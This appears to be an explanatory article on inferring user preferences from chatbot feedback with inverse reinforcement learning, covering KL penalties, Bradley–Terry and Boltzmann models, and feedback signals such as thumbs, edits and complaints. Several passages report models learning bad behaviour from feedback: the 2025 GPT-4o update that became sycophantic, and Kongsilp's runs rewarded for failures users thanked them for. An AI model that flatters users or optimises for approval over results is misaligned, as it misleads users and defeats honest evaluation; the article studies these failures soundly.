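# Inferring user preferences from feedback to language models with inverse reinforcement learning

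## What inverse reinforcement learning is and where user feedback enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they behave. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given measure of success, while IRL infers the measure from the behaviour. With a chatbot, the behaviour is what users do after reading its answers, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, rewriting a paragraph it drafted, rephrasing their question, or closing the window. A developer can try to infer from these reactions what users value in an answer, and then adjust the language model to give them more of it.

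### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, with two possible responses. One suggests a polite acknowledgement and drafts an apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

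A language model builds its response to the question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's *policy*, π(y|x), gives the probability of each possible response y to a conversation x. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the policy allows only the two responses above, the polite one with probability 0.6 and the blunt one with probability 0.4.

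A *reward function*, r(x, y), gives each response in its context a number for how much the person values it. For this student, it might be 1 for the polite response and 0 for the blunt one. Developers can't observe this function directly, and the student could hardly write it down for every question they might ask, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate it. A policy trained hard to maximize this estimate will also learn its errors.

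This is why developers usually add a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over the possible responses y.

Here π₀ is a reference policy, typically the model before the update. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times the divergence. Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). In the example, the polite response moves from 0.6 to about 0.80 with λ = 1, and to about 0.99 with λ = 0.25. The smaller λ is, the further the model can move from π₀ and the more closely it follows the reward model, including the reward model's errors.

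### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They used a Markov decision process, which formally describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards along the way. They wanted to learn skills from people who have them and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which remains a difficulty for the field.

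*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats text generation as a series of decisions in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. After "The color of the sky", choosing "is" and then "blue" takes two actions. Each action fully determines the next state, because the token is added to the end of the text. The reward is unknown, because no rule determines whether a student got good advice in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won. The reward therefore has to come from human data.

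Copying good behaviour directly is simpler than inferring a reward. In behaviour cloning, the basic method, developers train a policy to give high probability to whatever an expert did in each recorded situation. But a cloned policy does not represent what the expert was trying to achieve, so it offers little guidance in situations the recordings don't cover. A reward function can score new responses to new questions, and developers can then use those scores in training. However, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that demonstrations from one fixed environment only partly determine the reward, and that the inferred reward carries over only to sufficiently similar environments.

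A more basic reason to infer a reward function from user feedback, rather than imitate the feedback, is that a user's reaction is usually not an example of what the model should do. If a user writes "that isn't what I asked", a policy that copied the message would learn to complain. The complaint is useful only as evidence about a reward function. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about instructions, noting that imitation can work in small talk, where both sides play similar roles, but that people who give a bot instructions do not want instructions back.

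### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to infer rewards for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on example responses. They then show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one. Finally, they train the policy to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), InstructGPT scaled this method up to large language models in 2022.

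The middle step is IRL under another name, because an annotator's choice of the polite email is behaviour and the reward model is an attempt to explain it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalised this idea by treating any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made approximately in line with the person's reward function. In a comparison, the set is the two options on the screen, whereas in a demonstration it is everything the person could have done instead, which nobody lists. Even switching off a robot counts as a choice, because the person could have left it running. This approach makes many kinds of behaviour usable as evidence, but the three researchers acknowledge that anyone who guesses the unseen options wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

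The term "inverse RL" has a narrower and a wider sense. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) use it only for learning from demonstrations and distinguish it from RLHF, partly because people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. That is a fair objection to relying on demonstrations. The wider sense, which also covers learning from other evidence of what people want, is the practical one for user feedback, because a thumbs-down or an abandoned conversation carries information about what the user wanted without demonstrating it.

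### From annotators to users

Paid annotators compare responses using written guidelines, while users of a deployed model give feedback without instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) see this as the attraction of user feedback, because annotators' judgments are a proxy for the preferences of users, whose goals, contexts and values may be quite different. But without guidelines, a signal has no agreed meaning. Users of the Meta AI chatbot often used heart reactions to end a conversation warmly, so a heart may express a goodbye as much as approval of the answer.

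Users also normally see only one response, so the set of options behind their feedback is again unseen. When an annotator prefers a polite email to a blunt one, the record contains both texts. A student who gives the polite email a thumbs-up has also compared it with something, perhaps an expectation or another chatbot's answer, but the log doesn't include it.

Most chatbot messages get no reaction from users. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. In the first three and a half months of shared data, Xu and colleagues found a thumbs-up on about 2.3% of its messages and a thumbs-down on about 2.2%, and 31% of users gave any such feedback. On Meta AI, roughly one message in a thousand received a heart. A user who doesn't react may be content, bored, or unaware of the button, and there is little reason to think that users who react resemble those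 who don't.

Users' purposes can also make their feedback misleading. Xu and colleagues classified roughly 30% of BlenderBot 3 users as having adversarial or toxic conversations, though they call their cutoff (more than 5% of messages flagged by a safety classifier) relatively arbitrary. Even well-meaning users can mislead a model, because people seldom react positively to a refusal, even a correct one. As a result, the reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores.

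User feedback is still informative on average, but it is noisy. When crowdworkers re-judged samples of BlenderBot 3's messages, they rated 89.7% of the liked ones good, compared with 82.5% of those without feedback and 38.4% of those that users had flagged as off topic. Liked messages were thus rated good only about seven percentage points more often than messages without feedback, and more than a third of the "off topic" messages looked fine to independent readers.

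The last difference is where the data come from. A developer can collect annotators' comparisons once and train on a fixed set. After deployment, each updated policy generates the responses that users react to next, so the policy affects the data used to train it, as Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) noted in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*. If an update makes the chatbot almost never give blunt replies, user feedback will soon contain almost no new evidence about who liked them.

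### The task in one line

Ramachandran and Amir gave IRL a Bayesian form in 2007, combining prior knowledge with evidence from observed actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. For a deployed language model the same idea reads:

**P(reward | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | reward) × P(reward)**

The developer wants to know the left side, P(reward | feedback), which is how probable each candidate reward function is given what users did. P(reward) is how probable each candidate was before the feedback. P(feedback | reward) is the *human model*, an assumption about what feedback a person with given preferences would produce. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often.

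An invented example shows how much the inference depends on the human model. Suppose the student is equally likely to want short or thorough answers, and the chatbot gives a long one. Suppose also that people who want short answers complain about length 30% of the time, and the others 5% of the time. A complaint then raises the probability that this student wants short answers from 50% to 86%, while silence lowers it to 42%. If everyone were ten times less likely to complain, a complaint would still raise the probability to 86%, but silence would lower it only to 49%, so the developer would learn almost nothing from silence.

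The formula also implies an order of work:

1. *Record* the feedback, together with the conversation and the response that prompted it.
2. *Model the user*, by stating how preferences lead to feedback.
3. *Infer* the reward function, or a distribution over several.
4. *Update* the policy to score better on what the inference produced, usually with a KL penalty.
5. *Test* whether users are better off.

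The fifth step is easy to neglect. Bayes' rule assumes the human model is correct, so a wrong assumption about users can produce a confident but wrong answer and a worse chatbot. Many systems don't use the formula explicitly, and some train the policy on user reactions without a separate reward model. These systems still depend on assumptions about why users react as they do, but the assumptions are harder to see.

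### Chatbots that learned after release

Early experiments used recruited participants. In 2016 Li and colleagues trained a question-answering bot on replies from a simulated teacher and then from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who could correct its answers about films in their own words. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from each reply whether its partner was satisfied. When the partner seemed satisfied, their message became a new example for the bot to imitate. Otherwise the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and trained on predicting the answer.

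The test was to pick the right reply out of 20. With 20,000 conventional training examples, the added conversations raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%; with the full 131,000, the gain was only 1.6 points. Training on the bot's own responses lowered accuracy, even when the researchers kept only those that appeared to have pleased the partner. With 20,000 conventional examples, it fell to 22.7%. The "deployment" in the title was a crowdsourcing platform where workers were told to chat naturally, so the study doesn't show how unpaid users would have answered the bot's question.

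BlenderBot 3 talked with members of the public, and its developers planned from the start to learn from those conversations in large successive batches rather than message by message (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Evaluators rated 94.4% of responses from its successor, BlenderBot 3x, as good, up from 85.3%. The successor's reward model used crowdworkers' labels as well as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the improvement can't be attributed to user feedback alone.

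The trials of 2025 and 2026 involved far more users and produced results faster. Meta's experiment with heart reactions made them up to 28% more frequent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that included a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the thumbs data, one of several changes, probably contributed, and that the small group of users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it.

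Other developers have since trained models on more than button clicks. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations, with users' follow-up messages as the only feedback (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026). *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code editor company Cursor, describes a coding model that they retrain on users' live reactions and can replace as often as every five hours. Such frequent updates leave less time to notice when those reactions have been misread. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. On one benchmark, these users could not see whether the model had done their task, and 80% of the approved attempts were failures for which they had thanked it.

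## Choosing which user behaviour to learn from

User behaviour is evidence about a response only if people behave differently after a good response than after a bad one. The student's complaint about length, for example, was strong evidence only because people who want short answers were six times as likely as others to make it. So a developer choosing a signal has to ask how often the behaviour occurs and what else could cause it. Delay also weakens the evidence, because after a week it is hard to tell which of fifty responses brought a user back.

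### The candidate signals

| Behaviour | What it can reveal | What else could cause it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji reaction | Approval or disapproval of a response | Politeness, a goodbye, annoyance with the whole product | Within seconds |
| Follow-up message | What was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | A new request, a change of mind | At the next turn |
| Edit to the model's text | The wording the user wanted | Facts the model could not have known | Minutes to days later, often in another program |
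| Request to regenerate | Some dissatisfaction with the first attempt | Curiosity, or a wish for several versions | Within seconds |
| Copying or accepting output | The output looked usable | A plan to check or rewrite it elsewhere | Seconds to minutes later |
| Leaving the conversation | Possibly a failure | The user got what they came for | Only after a long enough silence |
| Coming back later | The product's overall value | Habit, or an employer's choice of tool | Days or weeks later |

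Ratings are fairly easy to interpret but rare. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Emoji reactions are also unevenly spread across topics. Han and colleagues found heart reactions mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the hearts give little evidence of how people like their tax questions answered.

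Ratings also mislead when unhappy users are more likely to give them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes, without measuring it, that users rate roughly 7% of the responses they like and about 2.5 times that share of the ones they dislike. If 70% of a chatbot's responses are good, then 4.9% of all responses get a thumbs-up and about 5.3% get a thumbs-down, so the chatbot appears to fail more often than it succeeds. The developer can't work out the true share of good responses from ratings alone, because the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down are only two numbers and there are three unknowns: the share of good responses, the chance that a user rates a good response, and the chance that a user rates a bad one.

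Feedback appears more often in follow-up messages, because people write those for their own purposes. How often depends on what counts as feedback. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of every message after the first, and it marked about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) also counted rephrased questions and requests for clarification, and found feedback in 77 of 223 conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied the same categories to 34 conversations from a different dataset and found feedback in the second message of 30 of them. A definition that counts nearly every reply as feedback may be too broad, because people also reply simply to make a new request.

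That second dataset was *WildChat*, the main public source for this kind of work. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts, and collected a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. The original collection ran from April 2023 to May 2024, so its responses come from models that are now old.

Edits are more specific than messages. In the talk *Learning from Naturally Occurring Human Feedback*, Gao (2024) gave the example of a user who turns a paragraph on the history of farming into terse bullet points. The edit shows what the user wanted but not why. They may always prefer bullet points, or they may be making slides. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* treats a single edit as a preference for the new text over the old, as an example of what the model should have written, and as a cost. Gao measures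 the cost by the edit distance between the two texts and argues that every use of a writing assistant yields such feedback. That is true only if an untouched draft counts as approval, but a user may also leave a draft unedited because they threw it away.

There is less evidence about regeneration and acceptance. A request to regenerate leaves two responses to the same prompt in the log. This resembles an annotator's comparison, but nobody asked the user which response was better. Nam and colleagues suggest regeneration as a possible sign of struggle but give no rate for it. They consider acceptance useful for code completion, where the user either takes the suggestion or doesn't, but not for chat, where there is often nothing to accept.

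Most dissatisfied users seem to leave without complaining. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations. It detected a failure in about 63% of them, and 79% of those failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", where the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. But 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user could not have complained about the answer in them. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible dropped to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

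A developer who learns only from complaints will miss many failures. Treating every departure as a failure would be no better, because a user who leaves with a good answer looks the same in the log as one who gave up.

Whether users come back is closer to what a company cares about, but it is a poor guide to individual responses. At Google, developers whose messages were more positive over four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. Outside researchers can barely study these signals. The newer WildChat-4.8M identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, which people change and share. After cleaning the data, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, about 1.4 per address.

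### Extracting feedback from conversation text

To learn from follow-up messages, a developer first has to find the ones that contain feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted feedback into five categories, which Liu and colleagues later adopted. The counts come from the 101 cases they found by hand:

- *Repeat or rephrase* (37): the user asks again in other words.
- *Correct* (18): the user points out a mistake and explains how to fix it, as in "No, I wanted...".
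- *Point out an error* (13): the user says the response is wrong and leaves it there.
- *Ask for clarification* (24): the user asks for something the response should have included.
- *Praise* (9): the user thanks the model or confirms that it was right.

The categories are useful in different ways. A correction shows what the response should have said, while "that's wrong" only rules out one response. If a rephrased question gets a better answer, the original and new answers can serve as a preference pair, although the user never compared them.

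For the automatic version, the researchers gave a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, the whole conversation and a description of each category, and asked it to copy out the words that contained feedback and name the category. A script then discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages. The researchers ran this method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models, and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from 115,312 conversations, with about 15 negative cases for every positive one. The imbalance makes sense because users have more to gain from correcting a model, which may get them a better answer, than from thanking it.

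The labelling model was only roughly accurate on the conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand. It marked 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the 101 real cases, giving a precision of 0.43 (the share of marked passages that were right) and a recall of 0.58 (the share of real cases it found). Only 38 also had the right category, although it never confused praise with criticism. Some mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer, which the labelling model marked as a request for clarification and the researchers as a new question.

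Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini and tested it on conversations in which they had labelled every user message after the first. The model chose the right label 49% of the time, up from 22% with the earlier prompt, but still found only 36% of the feedback. Liu and colleagues also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether a message contained feedback at all. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

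Coarser labels are easier to assign correctly. Nam and colleagues' sentiment labels matched human judgment in 75% of the cases they checked. The model initially mistook error messages that developers pasted in for anger, so the researchers added a step that isolates what the person wrote. Newer models agree with each other more, but they can agree on a wrong label. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of Potts and Sudhof's failure labels when they read the transcripts, and on 94% when both read the same short summary of signals instead.

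Labelling errors weaken every inference that follows, because the developer observes a label rather than the feedback itself:

P(label | reward) = Σ P(label | feedback) · P(feedback | reward), summed over the possible kinds of feedback.

The student's complaint about length in the earlier example raised the probability that they wanted short answers from 50% to 86%. If the labeller catches 58% of complaints and also reports a complaint in 3% of the messages that contain none, a reported complaint would raise the probability only to 77%.

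*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the process from labelling feedback to creating training data. It used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and found at least one sign in about 12.8% of them. Unfortunately, its labels matched those of human experts less well for dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50) than for satisfaction (0.69), and dissatisfaction was more than twice as common.

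The finished dataset has 20,281 preference pairs. In the GPT-4 version, the rejected response is usually the one the user complained about. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, then wrote the preferred response based on that summary. The user never saw this response, so it is GPT-4's guess about what would have pleased them.

### When users complain, and why

Liu and colleagues asked whether negative feedback indicates a bad response. In their hand-labelled conversations, negative feedback was common in later turns, while praise was rare throughout. They used automatic labels to sample 1,000 prompts that had led to negative feedback, 1,000 that had led to praise and 1,000 at random, from both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

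Dissatisfaction with the response itself remains the most likely explanation for most complaints. Models refused to help in less than 3% of responses in every group, and refusals were not noticeably more common before complaints. The prompts before complaints were slightly worse than average in LMSYS, where people come to compare models, but not in WildChat, where they more often have work to do. However, the automatic labels miss too much feedback to rule out refusals or bad prompts as explanations.

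Praise was a less reliable signal. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users also used praise to coax it further. A developer who rewards every response that users praise would therefore reward some of this compliance too.

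### Feedback for everyone and feedback for one person

A user's complaint can be sincere and accurate but still be a bad reason to change the model for everybody. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Under the 2024 categories this is a correction, and so is pointing out that the recipe leaves out boiling the pasta. But the omitted step is a fault in the response y, while the user's vegan diet is missing from the context x. A developer who treats the two alike will push the model towards vegan recipes for everyone.

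Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 47.9% of the negative feedback as feedback that should apply to all future users who ask the same question. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's classifications and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, but lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. So about half of the extracted feedback may be unsuitable for a shared reward function, although it could still help a model serve the person who gave it. The distinction is less clear for feedback on things like length or tone, where a single complaint may reflect one user's taste, but the same complaint from a thousand users may indicate a fault in the responses.

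### Whether the user can check the result

Feedback is limited by what the user knows, even when a developer reads it correctly. Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) distinguishes users who notice a failure but are polite about it from users who don't notice it.

In the shopping experiments, the user knew whether each purchase the model made was right, and a second model read the user's reactions to choose which attempts to use in the nightly training. When a user who had asked for loafers got nothing and wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me", the second model gave the attempt the top score. Three of five runs trained on one to three such messages on the first night. By the next day, those runs scored 0 to 3 out of 100, and they never recovered. Runs trained on the true outcomes reached about 62.

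Kongsilp then had the reader decide first whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and then whether the verdict was good. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. It also counted only 59% of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70%. Four of five new runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks but dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp doesn't know why. They had only about two approved attempts a day to learn from, compared with 20 or more for the runs trained on true outcomes.

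The second problem arose in the customer-service experiments because customers could not see the database that held the result, and careful reading could not solve it. Before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, so approval was a useful sign of success. The pattern was reversed for airline tasks, with approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. In some airline tasks the right answer was to refuse the customer's request, which may be why customers were happier with failures.

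All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, so the percentages may not carry over to real people, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them because a reaction can't contain information the user didn't have. Potts and Sudhof's real conversations fit this reasoning, since visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it break. A student can tell whether an email sounds polite but may not be able to check an answer about a drug interaction, so their thanks for that answer are evidence of how convincing it was.

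Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do instead of what they say. People don't return products or cancel bookings out of politeness, and these actions can expose failures that the user couldn't see at first. However, this feedback takes longer to arrive.

### Designing the feedback tool

Developers can also change the signal by choosing what users can click on. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, worked with eBay and inspected 40 products, of which 32 collected feedback on their AI features. Almost all of these asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback or asked for it in the same detail. Some collected both kinds on the web but only negative feedback on mobile, so a shift between web and mobile use could look like a change in the product's quality.

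The researchers also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Even when the screen showed only one generated item, participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. This makes training on the clicks seriously problematic, because the training data link each click to one response. Some participants who had a serious problem to report, such as harmful content, skipped the thumbs and looked for a menu or customer support instead.

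One simple fix was to place the thumbs below the output, where all participants noticed them, since some missed thumbs laid over an image. Most liked a short list of preset reasons and found eight a reasonable number, but many did not realise that they could pick more than one. Some thought a text box labelled "any other feedback" was only for problems missing from the list. Participants liked five-star ratings less than thumbs, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". The 13 participants all came from one company's user panel, so these findings indicate what can go wrong, but not how often.

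Improving the feedback form won't solve every problem. For example, users can't say with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that the product shouldn't answer that kind of question at all. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that companies should discuss with affected groups what language models are for, not only fit outputs to individual preferences.

### Criteria for choosing a signal

Han and colleagues, who admit that the choice often begins with "vibes", recommend a signal that is plentiful enough to train on, goes with long-term satisfaction and is easy to read as positive or negative. Those are sensible requirements, but a polite customer's thanks for a failed booking could meet all of them. Three more questions would catch most of the problems above:

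1. Could the user tell whether the response was good?
2. Does the behaviour clearly refer to one response?
3. Would the same change help other people who ask the same thing?

The best behaviour to learn from depends on the product. For a coding assistant, whether users keep the code after running it is probably better evidence than whether they say thank you. For a writing assistant, edits are the natural choice if the developer can see the final text. For a general chatbot, corrections in follow-up messages are a good starting point, because users make them fairly often and usually say what was wrong. Praise deserves less weight, and silence deserves hardly any until the developer has an independent way to tell satisfied users from those who gave up.

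## Modelling how a user's preferences produce feedback

Once a developer has chosen a signal, they still need a model of the user to interpret it. Silence after a long answer, for example, may mean that the user liked the answer or that complaining was too much trouble.

### Boltzmann rationality

Most human models start from Boltzmann rationality. A person with reward function r faces a set of options C, and chooses option c with probability

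P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C.

The coefficient β describes how reliably the person picks what they prefer. When the student chooses between the polite email, worth 1, and the blunt one, worth 0, they choose at random if β = 0. They pick the polite email 73% of the time if β = 1 and 95% of the time if β = 3. As β grows further, the chance that they pick the blunt email approaches zero.

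Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by modelling a person who settles for "good enough". They assume that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, and otherwise assume as little as possible about the person. The resulting choice probabilities follow a Boltzmann distribution, with a smaller β for a larger shortfall. Psychologists and economists used the same formula long before anyone applied it to chatbots.

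Under the formula, the chance that a user picks the worse of two options depends only on how much worse it is. Mistakes are therefore common when the options are nearly equal in worth and rare when they are far apart. This is plausible when the user is judging the tone of an email, but much less plausible when the user can't check the answers, however much better one of them is.

The formula also handles near-duplicates badly. Adding a second, almost identical blunt email to the student's options lowers the predicted chance of choosing the polite one from 73% to 58%, though the student's preferences haven't changed. This matters for text because almost any message has hundreds of close paraphrases.

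A careful user can also have a low β if they must choose between two answers they can't compare, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate. Such a user may choose differently on different days. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that this user will look irrational to a machine designed on the assumption that every pair has a better option. The apparent noise may therefore be a preference that the interface gave the user no way to express.

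### The Bradley–Terry model

When there are only two options, Boltzmann rationality becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(β · r(y₁)) / [exp(β · r(y₁)) + exp(β · r(y₂))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · r(y₁)) gives

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])) = σ(β · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]),

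where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Doubling all the rewards and halving β changes nothing either, which is why developers usually set β to 1 and let the rewards take up the scale.

Reward models in RLHF usually assume this model of human behaviour. It suits annotators' comparisons, but most user feedback has to be modelled with a different set of options.

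### An option set for each kind of feedback

To use the same formula for other behaviour, a developer has to specify what else the user could have done. Jeon and colleagues also call for a *grounding function*, which translates each option into something the reward function can score. This is needed because the reward function scores responses, and an option such as clicking a button isn't a response. In their robot example, pressing the off switch stands for what the robot has done so far followed by it standing still, and leaving the switch alone stands for the rest of the robot's plan. The table adapts their approach to a chatbot.

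| Feedback | The user's options | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Up or down | Up: this response. Down: the response the user expected |
| Edit | Keep the draft or change it | The original text and the edited text |
| Complaint or silence | Complain or move on | Complaining: a different kind of answer next time. Moving on: more of the same |
| Correction in words | Everything the user might have typed | The responses that would satisfy each message |
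| Request to regenerate | Keep the response or ask for another | The response on the screen, and what the user expects from a new attempt |

The entry for thumbs reflects experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how its behaviour compared with what they had expected. Suppose a response is worth 1 and β is 1. Among users who press a button, those who expected a response worth 0 would press thumbs-up 73% of the time, and those who expected one worth 2 would do so 27% of the time. A chatbot's approval could therefore fall because its users have come to expect more, even if its responses are no worse.

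A developer could treat an edited text as the user's choice from every text they could have written, rather than comparing it only with the draft. This extracts more information from each edit, but users tend to stop editing when a text is good enough, so the developer would wrongly infer that they wanted every awkward sentence they left in.

When a user gives several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the individual pieces, using a separate β for each kind. This assumes that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward function is known. A thumbs-down followed by a complaint about the same paragraph breaks that assumption, so multiplying their probabilities counts the same dissatisfaction twice.

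A user's choice of which kind of feedback to give, which Jeon and colleagues call a *meta-choice*, is also evidence of their preferences. If a user fixes two words in a draft instead of asking for a new one, this suggests the draft was close to what they wanted, which the edit alone might not show.

### How much silence tells a developer

The earlier example of a student who might want short answers used assumed rates of complaint for each kind of user. With Boltzmann rationality, a developer can derive those rates from what complaining is worth to the user. Suppose a user is equally likely to want brevity or to like length, the model gives a long answer, and β is 1. Complaining is worth +2 to a user who wants brevity and −2 to one who likes length, because it will make the next answer shorter. Moving on is worth 0 to both.

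A user who wants brevity complains with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88, and a user who likes length complains with probability 0.12. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability that the user wants brevity from 0.50 to 0.88, and silence lowers it to 0.12, so silence is as informative as a complaint in this model.

But complaining takes effort. If we subtract 3 for that effort, a complaint is worth −1 to the user who wants brevity and −5 to the other.

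| | Complaining is free | Complaining costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a complaint if the user wants brevity | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Chance of a complaint if the user likes length | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| "Wants brevity" after a complaint | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| "Wants brevity" after silence | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Share of all users who complain | 50% | 14% |

The complaint is now stronger evidence that the user wants brevity, since hardly anyone who likes long responses would bother to complain. Silence is now weak evidence that the user likes length, because most users who want brevity also stay silent. The two columns use the same log and differ only in the human model.

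The developer can use the last row to check the models. If far fewer than half of users complain about long answers, the cost-free model is probably wrong. But a complaint rate that matches the other model's prediction would not prove that model right, because many combinations of preferences and costs produce the same rate.

Errors in the human model also build up over repeated interactions. Suppose the same user receives ten long answers and never complains. If the effort of complaining lowers the user's reward by 3, the probability that they want brevity falls to about 4%. If complaining takes no effort, it falls to about two in a billion. A developer who left effort out of the model would be almost certain that this user prefers long answers.

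Even the 4% may be far too low. The calculation treats the ten silences as independent decisions, but some people never complain to a chatbot. If half of all users never do, whatever length they prefer, ten silences lower the probability only to 35%. After the first few silences, each further one is mostly evidence that this user doesn't complain.

### What a wrong option set does

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about what a person could have chosen. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

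They then ran simulations in which a person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the person's reward function using the wrong set of possible routes. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that used the right set. In every category of error, the median regret was zero, so a typical mistake did no harm. The averages were less reassuring:

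- If the best route was open to the person, average regret stayed within 0.04 of zero.
- If only the robot's list contained the best route, but the list also covered everything the person could do, average regret was 0.23.
- If the list contained a best route that the person didn't have and also left out some routes that they did have, average regret was 2.06, and the worst case reached 24.7.

In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of the person's preferences. A person choosing between two bad routes picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes that every other available route was shorter and had less lava, it infers that the person prefers long routes with more lava.

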